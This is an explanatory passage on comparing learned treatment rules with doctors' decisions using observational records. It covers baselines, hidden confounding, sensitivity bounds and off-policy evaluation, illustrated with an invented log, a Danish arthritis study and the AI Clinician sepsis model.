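The best doctors are a demanding baseline and hard to measure. Suppose 20 equally good doctors each see 50 patients, and every doctor's expected mortality is 17.4%. By chance, the lowest mortality among the 20 will average about 8%, far below what any rule based on the recorded facts could achieve in this log. An analyst can reduce the effect of luck by picking the best doctors on one half of their patients and measuring their results on the other half, but this does not correct for some doctors consistently getting easier cases.

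People aided by existing tools are the natural baseline for a hospital that already uses a risk score. If the hospital introduced the score partway through the records, the overall average describes neither the aided doctors nor the unaided ones. (Records that the new rule itself has influenced cause further trouble.)

### The Danish arthritis study

Hruza and colleagues compared a learned rule with both actual practice and an enforced guideline in rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammation of the joints. Patients usually start on an older, conventional drug such as methotrexate. The study concerned the doctor's next decision if the disease gets worse. The doctor can switch to or add another conventional drug, or use a biologic, an engineered protein that blocks part of the immune response.

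The researchers linked Danish laboratory, hospital and prescription registers and found 1,966 eligible adults who changed treatment between 2016 and 2018. Doctors gave 1,842 of them conventional drugs and 124, or 6%, a biologic. Follow-up started at the first recorded change. The outcome was the logarithm of C-reactive protein (CRP) at the first test between three months and a year later. CRP is a blood marker of inflammation, so lower values are better.

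Hruza and colleagues chose a short period because they did not expect the standard of care to change much within it. New biologics were still coming onto the market, so they limited their rules to two categories that were available throughout, "conventional" and "biologic".

The guideline came from EULAR, the European Alliance of Associations for Rheumatology, which had updated it in 2022, after the period of the records. It told doctors to sort patients by prognosis once the first treatment had failed. Smolen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *EULAR recommendations for the management of rheumatoid arthritis*, list the signs of a poor prognosis:

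- disease activity that stays moderate or high, including many swollen joints and high levels of inflammation markers
- autoantibodies, especially at high levels
- early erosion of the joints
- failure of two or more conventional drugs

A patient with any of these was supposed to get a biologic or a JAK inhibitor, a newer type of drug that blocks signals inside immune cells. Other patients were supposed to try another conventional drug.

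Hruza and colleagues checked this list against the information in the registers and ended up with a rule that uses only CRP. Patients with a CRP of at least 10 mg/L get a biologic, and patients below 10 get a conventional drug. (They label the group below 10 "poor prognosis", apparently by mistake, since a high CRP is the bad sign.) A patient with autoantibodies, eroded joints and a CRP of 8 qualifies for a biologic under the real guideline but not under this rule.

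Hruza and colleagues excluded JAK inhibitors because no patient in the data had taken one, which violated positivity. They did not know why none had. A protocol for another Danish study, *JAK-inhibitors and risk on serious viral infection, venous thromboembolism and cardiac events* (Faquetti, Vallejo-Yagüe and colleagues, 2023), may explain why. It describes these drugs as a third-line option in Denmark, for patients who had already failed on biologics or could not take them. Few patients would then have received one at the second decision. Whatever the reason, the "guideline" in Hruza and colleagues' study amounts to "biologics for patients with a CRP of 10 or more".

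The researchers learned their own rule by training a model on a separate random sample. The model's inputs were the first drug, the latest CRP, sex, marital status, immigrant background, years since diagnosis and three other illnesses. They used random Fourier features, which approximate a complicated function by a sum of waves, so that a linear model can capture curves and interactions.

The learned rule, which the method had selected as "optimal", did about as well as the doctors. Its estimated effect was close to zero, and the confidence intervals included zero. Enforcing the guideline, a single cut-off, led to lower inflammation than the standard of care. The guideline was never worse than the learned rule and, by some estimates, was better.

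Hruza and colleagues are cautious about these results. They may not have recorded every confounder, and their models may have been wrong, which they think is the most likely reason g-computation and weighting gave different estimates. They built the learned rule as a simple demonstration and did not expect it to beat a panel of experts. Because the guideline was newer than the records, the study could not show whether doctors who know the guideline improve on it when they depart from it. They recommend repeating the analysis after doctors have used the guideline for some years.

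The patients' characteristics make the guideline's advantage look even more fragile. Before the change of treatment, the median CRP was 7 and a quarter of patients had 16 or more. Between a quarter and a half of patients were therefore above the cut-off and would have received a biologic, compared with the 6% who did. Enforcing the "guideline" would put at least four times as many patients on biologics, so much of the comparison is between using more biologics and using fewer. Among the 124 patients who did get one, the median CRP was 8.9, so at most 62 were above the cut-off. The estimate uses the results of those 62 or fewer patients to predict what would happen to about 490 or more.

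CRP is also a doubtful outcome for this comparison. Smolen and colleagues warn that drugs acting on the signalling molecule interleukin-6 can lower CRP in patients who are not getting better. The Danish biologics included one of these drugs, tocilizumab. A rule that prescribes more biologics could therefore improve CRP more than it improves the disease.

In its March 2026 update, EULAR stopped sorting patients by prognosis at this step; 98% of its task force voted for the change. Smolen and colleagues explain that the advice to give lower-risk patients another conventional drug had rested mainly on expert opinion, and that failure of the first treatment is already a sign of poor prognosis. The guideline now recommends adding a biologic whenever conventional treatment fails to reach its target, with JAK inhibitors as a possible alternative. Anyone repeating the Danish study against the current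 guideline would have to estimate what happens when nearly everyone gets a treatment that 6% received.

### Why agreement with the rule is a different comparison

A concordance analysis compares cases where the human's action happened to match the rule's with cases where it did not, so it can be mistaken for a comparison between the rule and the doctors. In the invented log, the doctors agreed with the rule on 500 patients, of whom 12.0% died, and disagreed on the other 500, of whom 22.8% died. The difference is 10.8 points, more than three times the average rule effect of 3.4 points.

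Part of the excess is ordinary confounding, because high-risk patients make up 60% of the disagreements and only 20% of the agreements. Reweighting both groups to match the risk mix of the whole log changes the figures to 14.0% and 19.2% and reduces the difference to 5.2 points.

The remaining 1.8 points come from the choice of baseline, and no further adjustment will remove them. Mortality would be 19.2% if doctors always did the opposite of what the rule says, treating every low-risk patient and no high-risk patient. No doctor in the log practised like that. As a group, they agreed with the rule half the time, and their patients' average mortality of 17.4% includes the results of those decisions.

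The relation between the two quantities is exact. Let e(X) again be the probability that doctor and rule agree, and let D(X) be the average outcome with agreement minus the average outcome without it, among patients with recorded facts X. Then

E[Y(rule)] − E[Y] = E[(1 − e(X)) × D(X)]

With two possible actions, this is the earlier formula E[(r(X) − π(X)) × τ(X)] written in terms of agreement. The adjusted concordance analysis estimates E[D(X)], which leaves out 1 − e(X), the share of decisions the rule would change. In the log, E[D(X)] is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−10) = −5.2 points. This is calculated as if the rule changed every decision, but it changes a third of decisions in the low-risk group and three-quarters in the high-risk group.

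The gap between the concordance estimate and the effect of adopting the rule grows as doctors agree with the rule more often. If they agreed with it on 99% of patients in each risk group, an adjusted concordance analysis would still give a mortality difference of −5.2 points, but letting the rule decide every case would lower mortality by only about 0.05 points.

With more than two possible actions, the baseline is harder to describe, because "disagreement" covers every other action the doctors took. The adjusted difference still estimates how much it matters, on average, whether a patient gets the rule's choice or something else, but this is different from the gain from handing the decisions over to the rule.

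An analysis can validly use agreement between a patient's treatment and the rule's choice as a variable. Hruza and colleagues tested four estimators, two of which use agreement, and they used those two for the arthritis results. They then subtracted the average outcome of all patients, rather than the average among those whose treatment differed from the rule's choice, so they estimated the average rule effect.

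### How a poor baseline flatters a rule

Always doing the opposite of the rule is a very weak baseline, but more reasonable baselines can also be too weak. A complicated model can beat a bad simple rule without having learned anything that a good simple rule lacks. In *ABC'S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should compare AI models with current care and also with simpler rules or models. The simple rules must be ones that clinicians might sensibly use. They criticize the OVISS study, about when to start vasopressin in septic shock, for choosing simple rules that were not clinically relevant when the evidence suggested a benefit from starting earlier.

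Even a reasonably chosen baseline can overstate a rule's benefit if it is out of date. Suppose the doctors in the invented log gradually learn to treat every high-risk patient and leave low-risk patients untreated. The rule would no longer improve on their decisions, but an analysis of the old records would still find a benefit of 3.4 points. That estimate is correct for the period the records cover, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to use the rule today. In arthritis, a model trained on older records might beat the 2022 guideline mainly by prescribing biologics to more people, which the current guideline already recommends.

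In the invented log, the same rule's advantage ranged from a negligible half a point to an impressive four points, depending on which of the five baselines it was compared with. Researchers should therefore specify the baseline in the protocol, with its dates and the reason for choosing it, before anyone sees the results.

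## What if people acted on information that is not in the records?

The estimate of the rule's average outcome assumes no unmeasured confounding, whichever baseline researchers choose. This assumption is often doubtful because a database holds only part of what doctors notice about their patients.

### Frailty in the invented log

Doctors treated 100 of the 400 high-risk patients in the invented log, and 20 of them died. They left the other 300 untreated, and 90 of them died. The estimate for the rule, which treats all 400, assumes that only 20% of those 300 untreated patients would have died if treated.

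Suppose that 100 of the 400 patients were visibly frail. Frailty is not in the records, but the doctors could see it, and they treated none of the frail patients. Suppose also that treatment has no effect, so 50% of frail patients and 20% of the others die with or without it. Then 20 of the 100 treated patients die, because none of them is frail. Among the untreated, 50 of the 100 frail patients and 40 of the 200 others die, for a total of 90. These numbers match the log, but here the treated patients did better only because the doctors chose patients who were not frail.

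If the rule had treated all 400 patients, 110 would have died, the same number as under the doctors. The rule's only gain comes from sparing low-risk patients a slightly harmful treatment, so its true effect is −0.4 points, not the estimated −3.4.

Treatment might also harm frail patients. If it raised their mortality from 50% to 70%, the rule would cause 20 more deaths and do 1.6 points worse than the doctors. The log would still be the same, because no frail patient in it got the treatment.

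The next table adds a case in which treatment harms frail patients but helps the others. All four rows produce the same log.

| What is true of high-risk patients | Mortality of the frail, untreated / treated | Mortality of the others, untreated / treated | Average under the rule | True effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frailty makes no difference | 30% / 20% | 30% / 20% | 14.0% | −3.4 |
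| Treatment does nothing | 50% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 17.0% | −0.4 |
| Treatment harms the frail | 50% / 70% | 20% / 20% | 19.0% | +1.6 |
| Treatment harms the frail and helps the others | 30% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 19.0% | +1.6 |

Positivity also fails here, but the log doesn't show it. Doctors treated a quarter of the high-risk patients, so an analyst who checks the log will find plenty of treated cases. If the analyst later obtained data on frailty, they would find no treated frail patients and would still not know how treatment affects them.

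Hidden information can also make a rule look worse than it is. Suppose doctors reserved the treatment for the sickest high-risk patients, and only 10% of the 300 they left untreated would have died if treated. The rule's average death rate would then be 11.0%, and its true effect would be −6.4 points. To guess the direction of the error, we need to know what information the doctors used.

When a dying patient switches to comfort care, for example, doctors withdraw other treatments, and the records may not show why. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that software trained on such records may reproduce the pattern and give unsafe recommendations. It could advise withdrawing treatment from patients whose records look similar but who want to be treated.

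### Why the best rule can never lose

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding, which justifies the estimate, also rules out in advance the possibility that human judgement is better than the best rule.

Let Y be death, so that lower is better. Among cases with recorded facts x, the average outcome under human decisions is a weighted average over the actions people took:

E[Y | X = x] = Σ P(A = a | X = x) × E[Y | A = a, X = x]

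The sum runs over the actions a. By consistency and no unmeasured confounding, E[Y | A = a, X = x] equals E[Y(a) | X = x], the mortality there would be if everyone with facts x got action a. Therefore

E[Y | X = x] = Σ P(A = a | X = x) × E[Y(a) | X = x] ≥ min E[Y(a) | X = x]

where the minimum is over the actions. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. The right-hand side is the mortality under the best rule, which gives everyone with facts x whichever action has the lowest mortality. The inequality holds for every x, so it holds for the whole population.

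In the log, low-risk patients have a mortality of 12% with treatment and 10% without. Doctors treated a third of them, so the group's overall mortality had to fall between those rates, and it was 10.7%. High-risk patients have a mortality of 20% with treatment and 30% without, and their overall mortality was 27.5%. If we assume that these four rates would stay the same whichever patients in each group were treated, the doctors can at best tie with a rule that picks the option with the lower mortality for each group. This assumption treats any variation in the doctors' choices among patients with the same recorded facts as noise.

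Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, prove this result and point out an awkward consequence. Suppose a doctor says her judgement is better than the best rule because she uses information unavailable to the rule. An analyst who assumes no unmeasured confounding has already assumed that she is wrong, because that information would be an unmeasured confounder.

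The last row of the frailty table is a case where she is right. Among high-risk patients, 32.5% would die with treatment and 30% without it, so the best rule that uses only recorded risk is to treat nobody, which gives a mortality of 18.0%. The doctors did better than any such rule, at 17.4%, because they kept the treatment away from frail patients. An analyst who assumed no unmeasured confounding would wrongly report that treating all high-risk patients beats the doctors by 3.4 points.

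The result applies only to the best rule, so an emulated trial can still show that some other rule is worse than human decisions. For example, a rule that treats only the low-risk patients in the log has an estimated mortality of 19.2%. A learned rule can also fall short of the best one because of limited data or a poor model, which may have happened in the Danish arthritis study. But when researchers have picked a rule because it seemed the best, a finding that it beats the doctors is weak evidence about the doctors' judgement, because the method could not have produced any other result, apart from chance and modelling errors.

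Hruza and colleagues have the same problem. They want to compare rules with the standard of care partly because doctors may use information that researchers don't have. Their model lets unrecorded information influence treatment, but it assumes this information is independent of every unrecorded factor that affects the outcome. Such information would not help a doctor who already has the recorded facts.

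### Asking doctors what they would do

Stensrud and colleagues propose using the doctor's judgement as an input to the rule. The doctor says what she intends to do before the rule returns an action, and the rule uses her answer along with the recorded facts. Her answer reflects some of the information she has that is not in the records.

A rule that can use her intention could always follow it, which reproduces current practice, or always ignore it, which gives an ordinary rule. The best such rule, which Stensrud and colleagues call superoptimal, is therefore at least as good as current practice and any ordinary rule.

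To decide when the rule should override the doctors, we need three averages for each kind of patient: the outcome under the doctors' decisions, the outcome if everyone were treated, and the outcome if nobody were. Treating nobody would change the treatment only of patients whom the doctors would treat. If mortality would be higher than under the doctors' decisions, their decisions to treat help on average, and the rule should keep them. If mortality would be lower, the rule should override them. Comparing the doctors' decisions with treating everyone shows in the same way whether the rule should keep their decisions not to treat.

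We can try this on the case where treatment harms the frail and helps the others.

| Recorded risk | Mortality under the doctors | If nobody is treated | If everyone is treated | What the combined rule does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.7% | 10.0% | 12.0% | Treats nobody, whatever the doctor intends |
| High | 27.5% | 30.0% | 32.5% | Follows the doctor |

The combined rule has a mortality of 17.0%, compared with 17.4% for the doctors and 18.0% for the best rule that ignores their intentions.

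The difficulty is where the 30.0% and 32.5% come from. An analyst of the log would put them at 30% and 20%. Ordinary records and the usual assumption are no use here, because if there is no unmeasured confounding, the doctor's intention adds nothing to the recorded facts and the best rule ignores it. Stensrud and colleagues describe several kinds of data that would do:

- a randomized trial of the treatment, combined with ordinary records from the same population
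- a trial with three arms, in which patients get the treatment, don't get it, or get whatever the doctor prefers
- a trial that records each doctor's or patient's preference before randomization
- records that contain an instrument, something that changes who gets treated but affects outcomes in no other way

If using the intention improves outcomes in such a study, there must be unmeasured confounding, so researchers can use this as a test for it.

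Stensrud and colleagues tried the method on data about 13,011 deteriorating patients whom doctors at 48 British hospitals had assessed for intensive care in 2010–2011. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient within four hours, and they admitted 10,478 in that time. The recorded facts were age, sex and a score for organ failure. The instrument was whether intensive-care bed occupancy was higher or lower than usual, since doctors admit fewer patients when beds are scarce.

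| Who decides | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 85% to 86% |
| Best rule from recorded facts | 93% | 40% to 100% |
| Rule that also uses the doctor's decision | 97% | 77% to 100% |
| Rule that also uses the decision and bed occupancy | 98% | 77% to 100% |

The estimates are in the order the theory predicts, but the intervals are far too wide to show that any rule would beat the doctors. Stensrud and colleagues warn against strong conclusions. The instrument is also open to doubt, because on a crowded day the staff may be stretched and patients may do worse as a result.

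The last row shows how a fact can become useful once we know the doctor's decision. We can learn little from the number of free beds alone about how sick a patient is. But if a doctor wants to admit someone when the unit is nearly full, that patient is probably very sick.

Sometimes the data show which decision is better for patients with one intention but not for those with the other. Stensrud and colleagues reanalyse a trial of vitamin A in northern Sumatra, which offered supplements to preschool children in randomly chosen villages. Children in the other villages could not get them, so the trial has no data on what happens when a child who would have turned down the supplement takes it. Among children who would take it when offered, the supplement raised one-year survival by 0.32 percentage points. For the others, its effect could be anywhere from −33 to +0.69 percentage points.

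The best rule may even be to do the opposite of what people intend. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who noticed high mortality from childbed fever on a prestigious maternity ward. Doctors were coming to the ward from autopsies without washing their hands, so patients sent there for the best care would have been safer elsewhere. A hospital that finds a pattern like this should probably look for the cause before it starts reversing its doctors' decisions.

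The method also depends on doctors' intentions staying as informative as they were in the data. A doctor may answer differently if she knows that software will process her answer, and she will presumably decide differently if she learns that her past decisions did harm. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking her what she would have decided had she not seen the results, but that seems hard for anyone to answer.

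Repeated decisions make this harder. Once software controls the treatment, doctors have little reason to think about what they would have done, and after being overruled several times they may stop answering carefully. Laurendeau and colleagues note that trials that randomize patients several times in a row usually do not record intentions. One such trial, of 630 people with chronic lower back pain, did not record what the physicians would have recommended.

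One proposed solution is to let the doctor decide up to some point and then hand the remaining decisions to the algorithm, which also has access to the doctor's earlier choices. The algorithm needs no further input from the doctor after the handover, which can come at a different time for each patient. Because the handover could also come at the very start or never, the best rule of this kind is at least as good as either the algorithm or the doctors alone.

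### When the analyst knows more than the rule will

Sometimes the records contain information that will not be available when the rule is in use, such as a protected characteristic that the law keeps out of a credit decision, or a test that most hospitals don't run. If that information influenced both past decisions and outcomes, the problem is called *runtime confounding*, a term from *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020).

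*Using Propensity Scores to Develop and Evaluate Treatment Rules with Observational Data* (Roth and Simon, 2019) recommends asking whether each recorded fact influenced past treatment and whether future users of the rule will have it in the same form. The paper gives examples of all four combinations of answers.

| | Future users will have it | Future users will not have it |
|---|---|---|
| It influenced past treatment | Age | One hospital's own way of judging prognosis |
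| It did not influence past treatment | Activity of genes that doctors could not yet interpret | A study ID number |

The analyst has to adjust for everything in the first row, but the rule can use only what is in the first column. The analyst therefore has to adjust for the hospital's judgement of prognosis while keeping it out of the rule. A common mistake is to delete such facts from the data because the rule can't use them, which turns a recorded confounder into a hidden one.

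Suppose the log does record frailty, from an assessment that other hospitals don't carry out, and that doctors treated a few frail patients.

| High-risk patients | Treated | Deaths | Not treated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 10 | 5 | 90 | 45 |
| Others | 90 | 15 | 210 | 45 |

The totals are the same as before, and the rule again treats all high-risk patients regardless of frailty. This time, however, the analyst can see that mortality with treatment is 50% for the 100 frail patients and 16.7% for the 300 others. Under the rule, 100 of these 400 patients would die, rather than the 80 that an analyst without the frailty data would expect. Average mortality under the rule is therefore 16.0% rather than 14.0%, and the rule's effect is −1.4 points.

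With weighting, the correction affects only the probability of treatment. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, give the general form for a sequence of decisions. Each weight is the rule's probability of the action, based only on the information that will be available to the rule, divided by the human's probability of the action, based on everything in the records. Doctors treated one in ten frail patients and three in ten of the others, so each treated frail patient counts 10 times and each of the other treated patients counts 3.33 times, and 5 × 10 + 15 × 3.33 = 100.

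The proof that the best rule can't do worse than doctors also doesn't apply under runtime confounding, because it assumes the rule uses all the facts in the adjustment. If the deployed rule lacks some of those facts, doctors who use them may do better than any rule that could be deployed, and the records can show this.

Kim and colleagues also estimate how much worse decisions are without the missing facts. They use half of the data to learn two rules, one using all the information and the other using only what will be available when the rule is applied, and compare the two on the other half. A hospital can then weigh the difference against the cost of collecting the facts. In the example above, knowing about frailty would not prevent any deaths, because treatment makes no difference to frail patients, but it would spare 100 people a pointless treatment.

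These methods still require the records to contain every confounder, including any the rule can't use. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026), which computes ranges for individual outcomes in this setting, lists its untestable causal assumptions as a limitation.

### How much hidden information would it take?

If researchers can't rule out hidden information, they can work out how influential it would have to be to change the conclusion. A widely used measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

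E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value formula comes from a limit on how far a hidden fact can distort a risk ratio. If the fact multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most R₁, and is at most R₂ times as common in one treatment group as in the other, it can distort the ratio by a factor of at most R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1). The E-value is the value that R₁ and R₂ must both take for this factor to equal the observed ratio. If the observed ratio is below 1, we use its inverse.

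In the log, 20% of treated and 30% of untreated high-risk patients died. The untreated death rate was 1.5 times the treated rate, so E = 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37. A hidden fact that multiplied the risk of death by 2.37 and was 2.37 times as common among untreated patients could explain the whole difference, but one weaker in both respects could not. In the case where treatment does nothing, frailty was strong enough to explain it, because it multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 and occurred only among untreated patients.

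An E-value is easier to interpret when compared with facts that are in the records. Being at high risk triples mortality among untreated patients, but high-risk patients are only 1.3 times as common among the untreated as among the treated. A hidden fact with both ratios at 2.37 would be linked much more closely to the doctors' choices than recorded risk is. A link that close is possible, because doctors may well base their choices on things they can see but the database doesn't record.

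The E-value also doesn't account for chance unless we calculate it from the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. Here the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.43 to 1.02. Because this includes 1, the E-value for the interval is 1, meaning that chance could explain the difference without any confounding. The formula is also designed for comparing treated with untreated patients. The two arms compared to estimate the average rule effect share patients, so an E-value like the one reported for vasopressin in the OVISS study does not directly measure how robust that effect is.

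A negative control, which is a comparison where the treatment cannot have had an effect, can sometimes reveal hidden confounding. For example, a flu vaccine doesn't prevent deaths in summer, so if vaccinated old people also die less often in summer than unvaccinated people with the same recorded facts, they were probably healthier to begin with. In the log, an analyst could check whether untreated high-risk patients died more often than treated ones from causes that the treatment can't influence.

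Finding no difference is reassuring only if the hidden fact would also have affected the control. Frailty, for example, might not affect deaths from inherited diseases. Some methods use several such variables as imperfect stand-ins for the hidden fact to correct the estimate. Liao and colleagues do this for rules that will be used in a different population from the one in the records, but their method also assumes that the stand-ins reflect the hidden fact closely enough. They tested it in numerical experiments.

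### Bounds on the rule's effect

The marginal sensitivity model replaces the assumption of no hidden information with a limit on its influence. It assumes that the odds that a doctor treats a patient, given everything the doctor knows, are always between 1/L and L times the odds given only the recorded facts. If L = 1, there is no unmeasured confounding. For larger values of L, the analyst calculates the best and worst average outcome the rule could have.

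In the log, the doctors did what the rule recommends for 500 patients, of whom 60 died. For the other 500, the estimate is 80 deaths under the rule, with 60 in the high-risk group and 20 in the low-risk group. Only the estimate of 80 depends on the assumption, because the deaths among the first 500 patients were recorded.

Doctors treated one in four patients in the high-risk group, so each treated patient stands in for three untreated ones. If the odds of treatment could be off by a factor of L, a treated patient might stand in for as few as 3/L or as many as 3L. In the worst case, each of the 20 treated patients who died stands in for 3L untreated ones, which makes 60L deaths. The same reasoning gives at most 20L deaths in the low-risk group. The highest possible mortality under the rule is therefore 0.06 + 0.08L, and the lowest is 0.06 + 0.08/L.

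| L | Chance of treatment for a high-risk patient | Mortality under the rule | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 14.0% | −3.4 |
| 1.2 | 22% to 29% | 12.7% to 15.6% | −4.7 to −1.8 |
| 1.43 | 19% to 32% | 11.6% to 17.4% | −5.8 to 0.0 |
| 2 | 14% to 40% | 10.0% to 22.0% | −7.4 to +4.6 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 6.0% to 56.0% | −11.4 to +38.6 |

The rule's advantage is no longer certain once L reaches about 1.43. At that point, doctors might have treated some high-risk patients with a probability of 19% and others with a probability of 32%, instead of 25% for everyone. That is a modest amount of hidden judgement. By comparison, an analyst who left recorded risk out of the propensity model would get odds that were wrong by a factor of up to 1.29. Something only a little more influential than recorded risk could wipe out the advantage. (The bounds in the table also treat the death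 rates as exact, so intervals that allowed for chance would be wider.)

The model assumes that every patient had some chance of each action, even given the hidden facts. In the original frailty example, doctors never treated frail patients, so their odds of treatment were zero and no finite L describes the case. The model is less suited to hidden facts that determine the decision than to those that only influence it.

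The 60 deaths among patients on whom the doctors and the rule agreed are the same in both arms, so they cancel out. The comparison depends only on the other 500 patients, of whom 114 died under the doctors and at most 80L would die under the rule. Guerdan and three colleagues apply this idea in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* to cases where the human average is also partly unknown, because nobody learns the outcome for people the humans did not select.

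Suppose the same 600 out of 1,000 patients would go untested for a disease whether doctors or an algorithm made the decisions. If an analyst calculates the lowest and highest possible number of missed diagnoses for each policy separately and then subtracts, the resulting range includes the impossible case where all 600 are sick under one policy and healthy under the other. Bounding the difference directly excludes that case, which narrows the range without any further assumption about hidden information.

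Guerdan and colleagues tried both calculations on about 48,000 synthetic records, modelled on real ones, of patients considered for a programme for people with high medical needs. In the original data, physicians had decided whom to enrol with the help of a risk score. The alternative was to enrol everyone above a cutoff on the algorithm's score. The researchers compared the two policies on the share of rejections that were correct. Using the marginal sensitivity model, they found that the algorithm alone did worse than physicians with the score. The direct bounds excluded zero in every subgroup except white patients under 65, while the separate bounds included zero in every group except patients aged 65 and over. The data are synthetic, and the researchers don't regard the result as conclusive about the programme. It does show that humans can come out ahead in an analysis that allows for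 hidden information.

Researchers can also use such bounds to choose a rule. Kallus and Zhou take a cautious approach and look for the rule whose worst possible result, compared with a baseline, is as good as possible. Stensrud and colleagues point out that the guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline holds only if the baseline is a rule that uses only recorded facts, such as treating nobody. It does not cover a comparison with doctors who act on information that is not in the records.

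These bounds also cannot improve on the rule that would be best if nothing were hidden. The range of possibilities always includes that case, so no other rule can beat this one across the whole range. *Estimating and Improving Dynamic Treatment Regimes With a Time-Varying Instrumental Variable* (2021) reaches this conclusion, and also finds that an instrument can improve on that rule because it adds information about what is hidden.

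With sequences of decisions, the bounds quickly become very wide, because errors in the weights multiply from one decision to the next. In the log, the rule's advantage remained when hidden information could change each weight by a factor of 1.2. Over ten decisions, errors of that size could make the combined weight wrong by a factor of about six. Namkoong and colleagues have extended a related model, by Paul Rosenbaum, to sequences of decisions.

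## What if the rule recommends what people rarely did?

Records that contain every confounder may still be of little use for evaluating a rule if people seldom or never did what it recommends. The positivity assumption fails if they never did it. If they did it rarely, the assumption technically holds, but a handful of cases can determine the result.

We can see the difference by changing the high-risk group in the invented log and leaving the low-risk group alone. As before, the rule treats all 400 high-risk patients and nobody else. Treatment would lower their mortality from 30% to 20%, so the true average mortality under the rule is 14.0%. Now suppose the doctors treated none of these 400 patients, and 120 of them died. Average mortality under the doctors is then 18.4%.

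| Method | Estimated mortality under the rule | What happens to the 400 high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 6.0% | They count as if none had died |
| Weighting, with the weights rescaled to add up to one | 10.0% | They drop out |
| Outcome model that assumes treatment works the same way in both groups | 18.8% | They get the 2-point harm seen in low-risk patients |
| Doubly robust, with the same outcome model | 18.8% | The same, since there are no treated patients to correct the model |
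| No assumption about treated high-risk patients | 6.0% to 46.0% | Anywhere from 0 to 400 of them die |

An analyst will notice the problem by checking the weights, which add up to 600 instead of 1,000. The outcome model's output doesn't reveal the problem. The model estimates that the rule does slightly worse than the doctors, with an ordinary confidence interval, even though the data contain no treated high-risk patients.

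Now suppose the doctors treated four of the 400, picked more or less at random. With weighting, each of the four counts as 100 patients. If none of them dies, the estimate for the rule is 6.0%. If one dies it is 16.0%, and if two die it is 26.0%. Over many such logs the estimates would average the correct 14.0%, but no single log could produce that number. The outcome model's estimate is steadier but too high. It stays between about 18.5% and 19.0% whether none, one or two of the four die, because the model relies almost entirely on the low-risk patients.

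### Many decisions in a row

Doctors in intensive care adjust treatment every few hours, so a rule that replaced them would have to make a sequence of decisions. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such sequences. In this field, off-policy evaluation means estimating a rule's value from decisions someone else made. Many of its methods build on importance sampling, which extends inverse probability weighting to several steps.

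Let Sᵢₜ be the recorded state of patient i at step t, and Aᵢₜ the action the doctor took. The patient's weight is a product over all steps:

wᵢ = Πₜ [ p_rule(Aᵢₜ | Sᵢₜ) / p_human(Aᵢₜ | Sᵢₜ) ]

The numerator is the rule's probability of taking the doctor's action, which is 1 or 0 if the rule always recommends a single action. The denominator is the doctors' probability of taking it. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the denominator is mathematically the propensity score. "Off-policy" means only that the data came from a different rule. To interpret the result as the effect of using the rule, we still need consistency and no unmeasured confounding, now at every step.

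Importance sampling averages the weighted outcomes over all n patients, while weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights:

Importance sampling: (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ

Weighted importance sampling: Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Importance sampling is correct on average when the probabilities are right, but a few large weights can push the estimate to impossible values, such as a mortality of 300%. Weighted importance sampling always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, but it is biased in small samples. If only one patient has a non-zero weight, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

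The effective sample size shows how much information remains after weighting:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the original log, 400 patients have a weight of 1.5 and 100 have a weight of 4, so 500 patients contribute but the effective sample size is 400. In the version with four treated high-risk patients, 404 patients contribute and the effective sample size is 24.

The share of patients whose treatment matches the rule throughout shrinks very quickly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose doctors do what the rule recommends with probability 0.9 at each step, independently of earlier steps. After 10 steps, 0.9¹⁰ or 35% of patients still match. After 120 steps, which is five days of hourly decisions, about 3 in a million do. A database of 17,000 patients would probably contain no match at all, and any patient who did match would have a weight of about 310,000.

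### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known system evaluated this way, the AI Clinician. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but the doses vary widely from doctor to doctor.

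Komorowski and colleagues started with 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, recorded in the public MIMIC-III database. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and used a clustering algorithm to assign each step to one of 750 patient states. Five dose levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. They used most of the records to count how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. An algorithm then found the action with the highest expected score in each state, where a patient who was alive after 90 days scored +100 and one who died scored −100.

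The researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, each from a different random part of the data. They used weighted importance sampling on the remaining Boston patients to choose the version whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, with death in hospital as the outcome. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician's choices and 56.9 for the doctors' choices. The researchers concluded that the value of the system's choices was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, a strategy that randomized trials have since tested.

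A value of 84.5 corresponds to mortality of at most about 8%, while 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital. Halving deaths from sepsis just by changing the doses of two standard treatments would be extraordinary. According to the paper, attempts to develop new treatments had all failed for 10 to 15 years.

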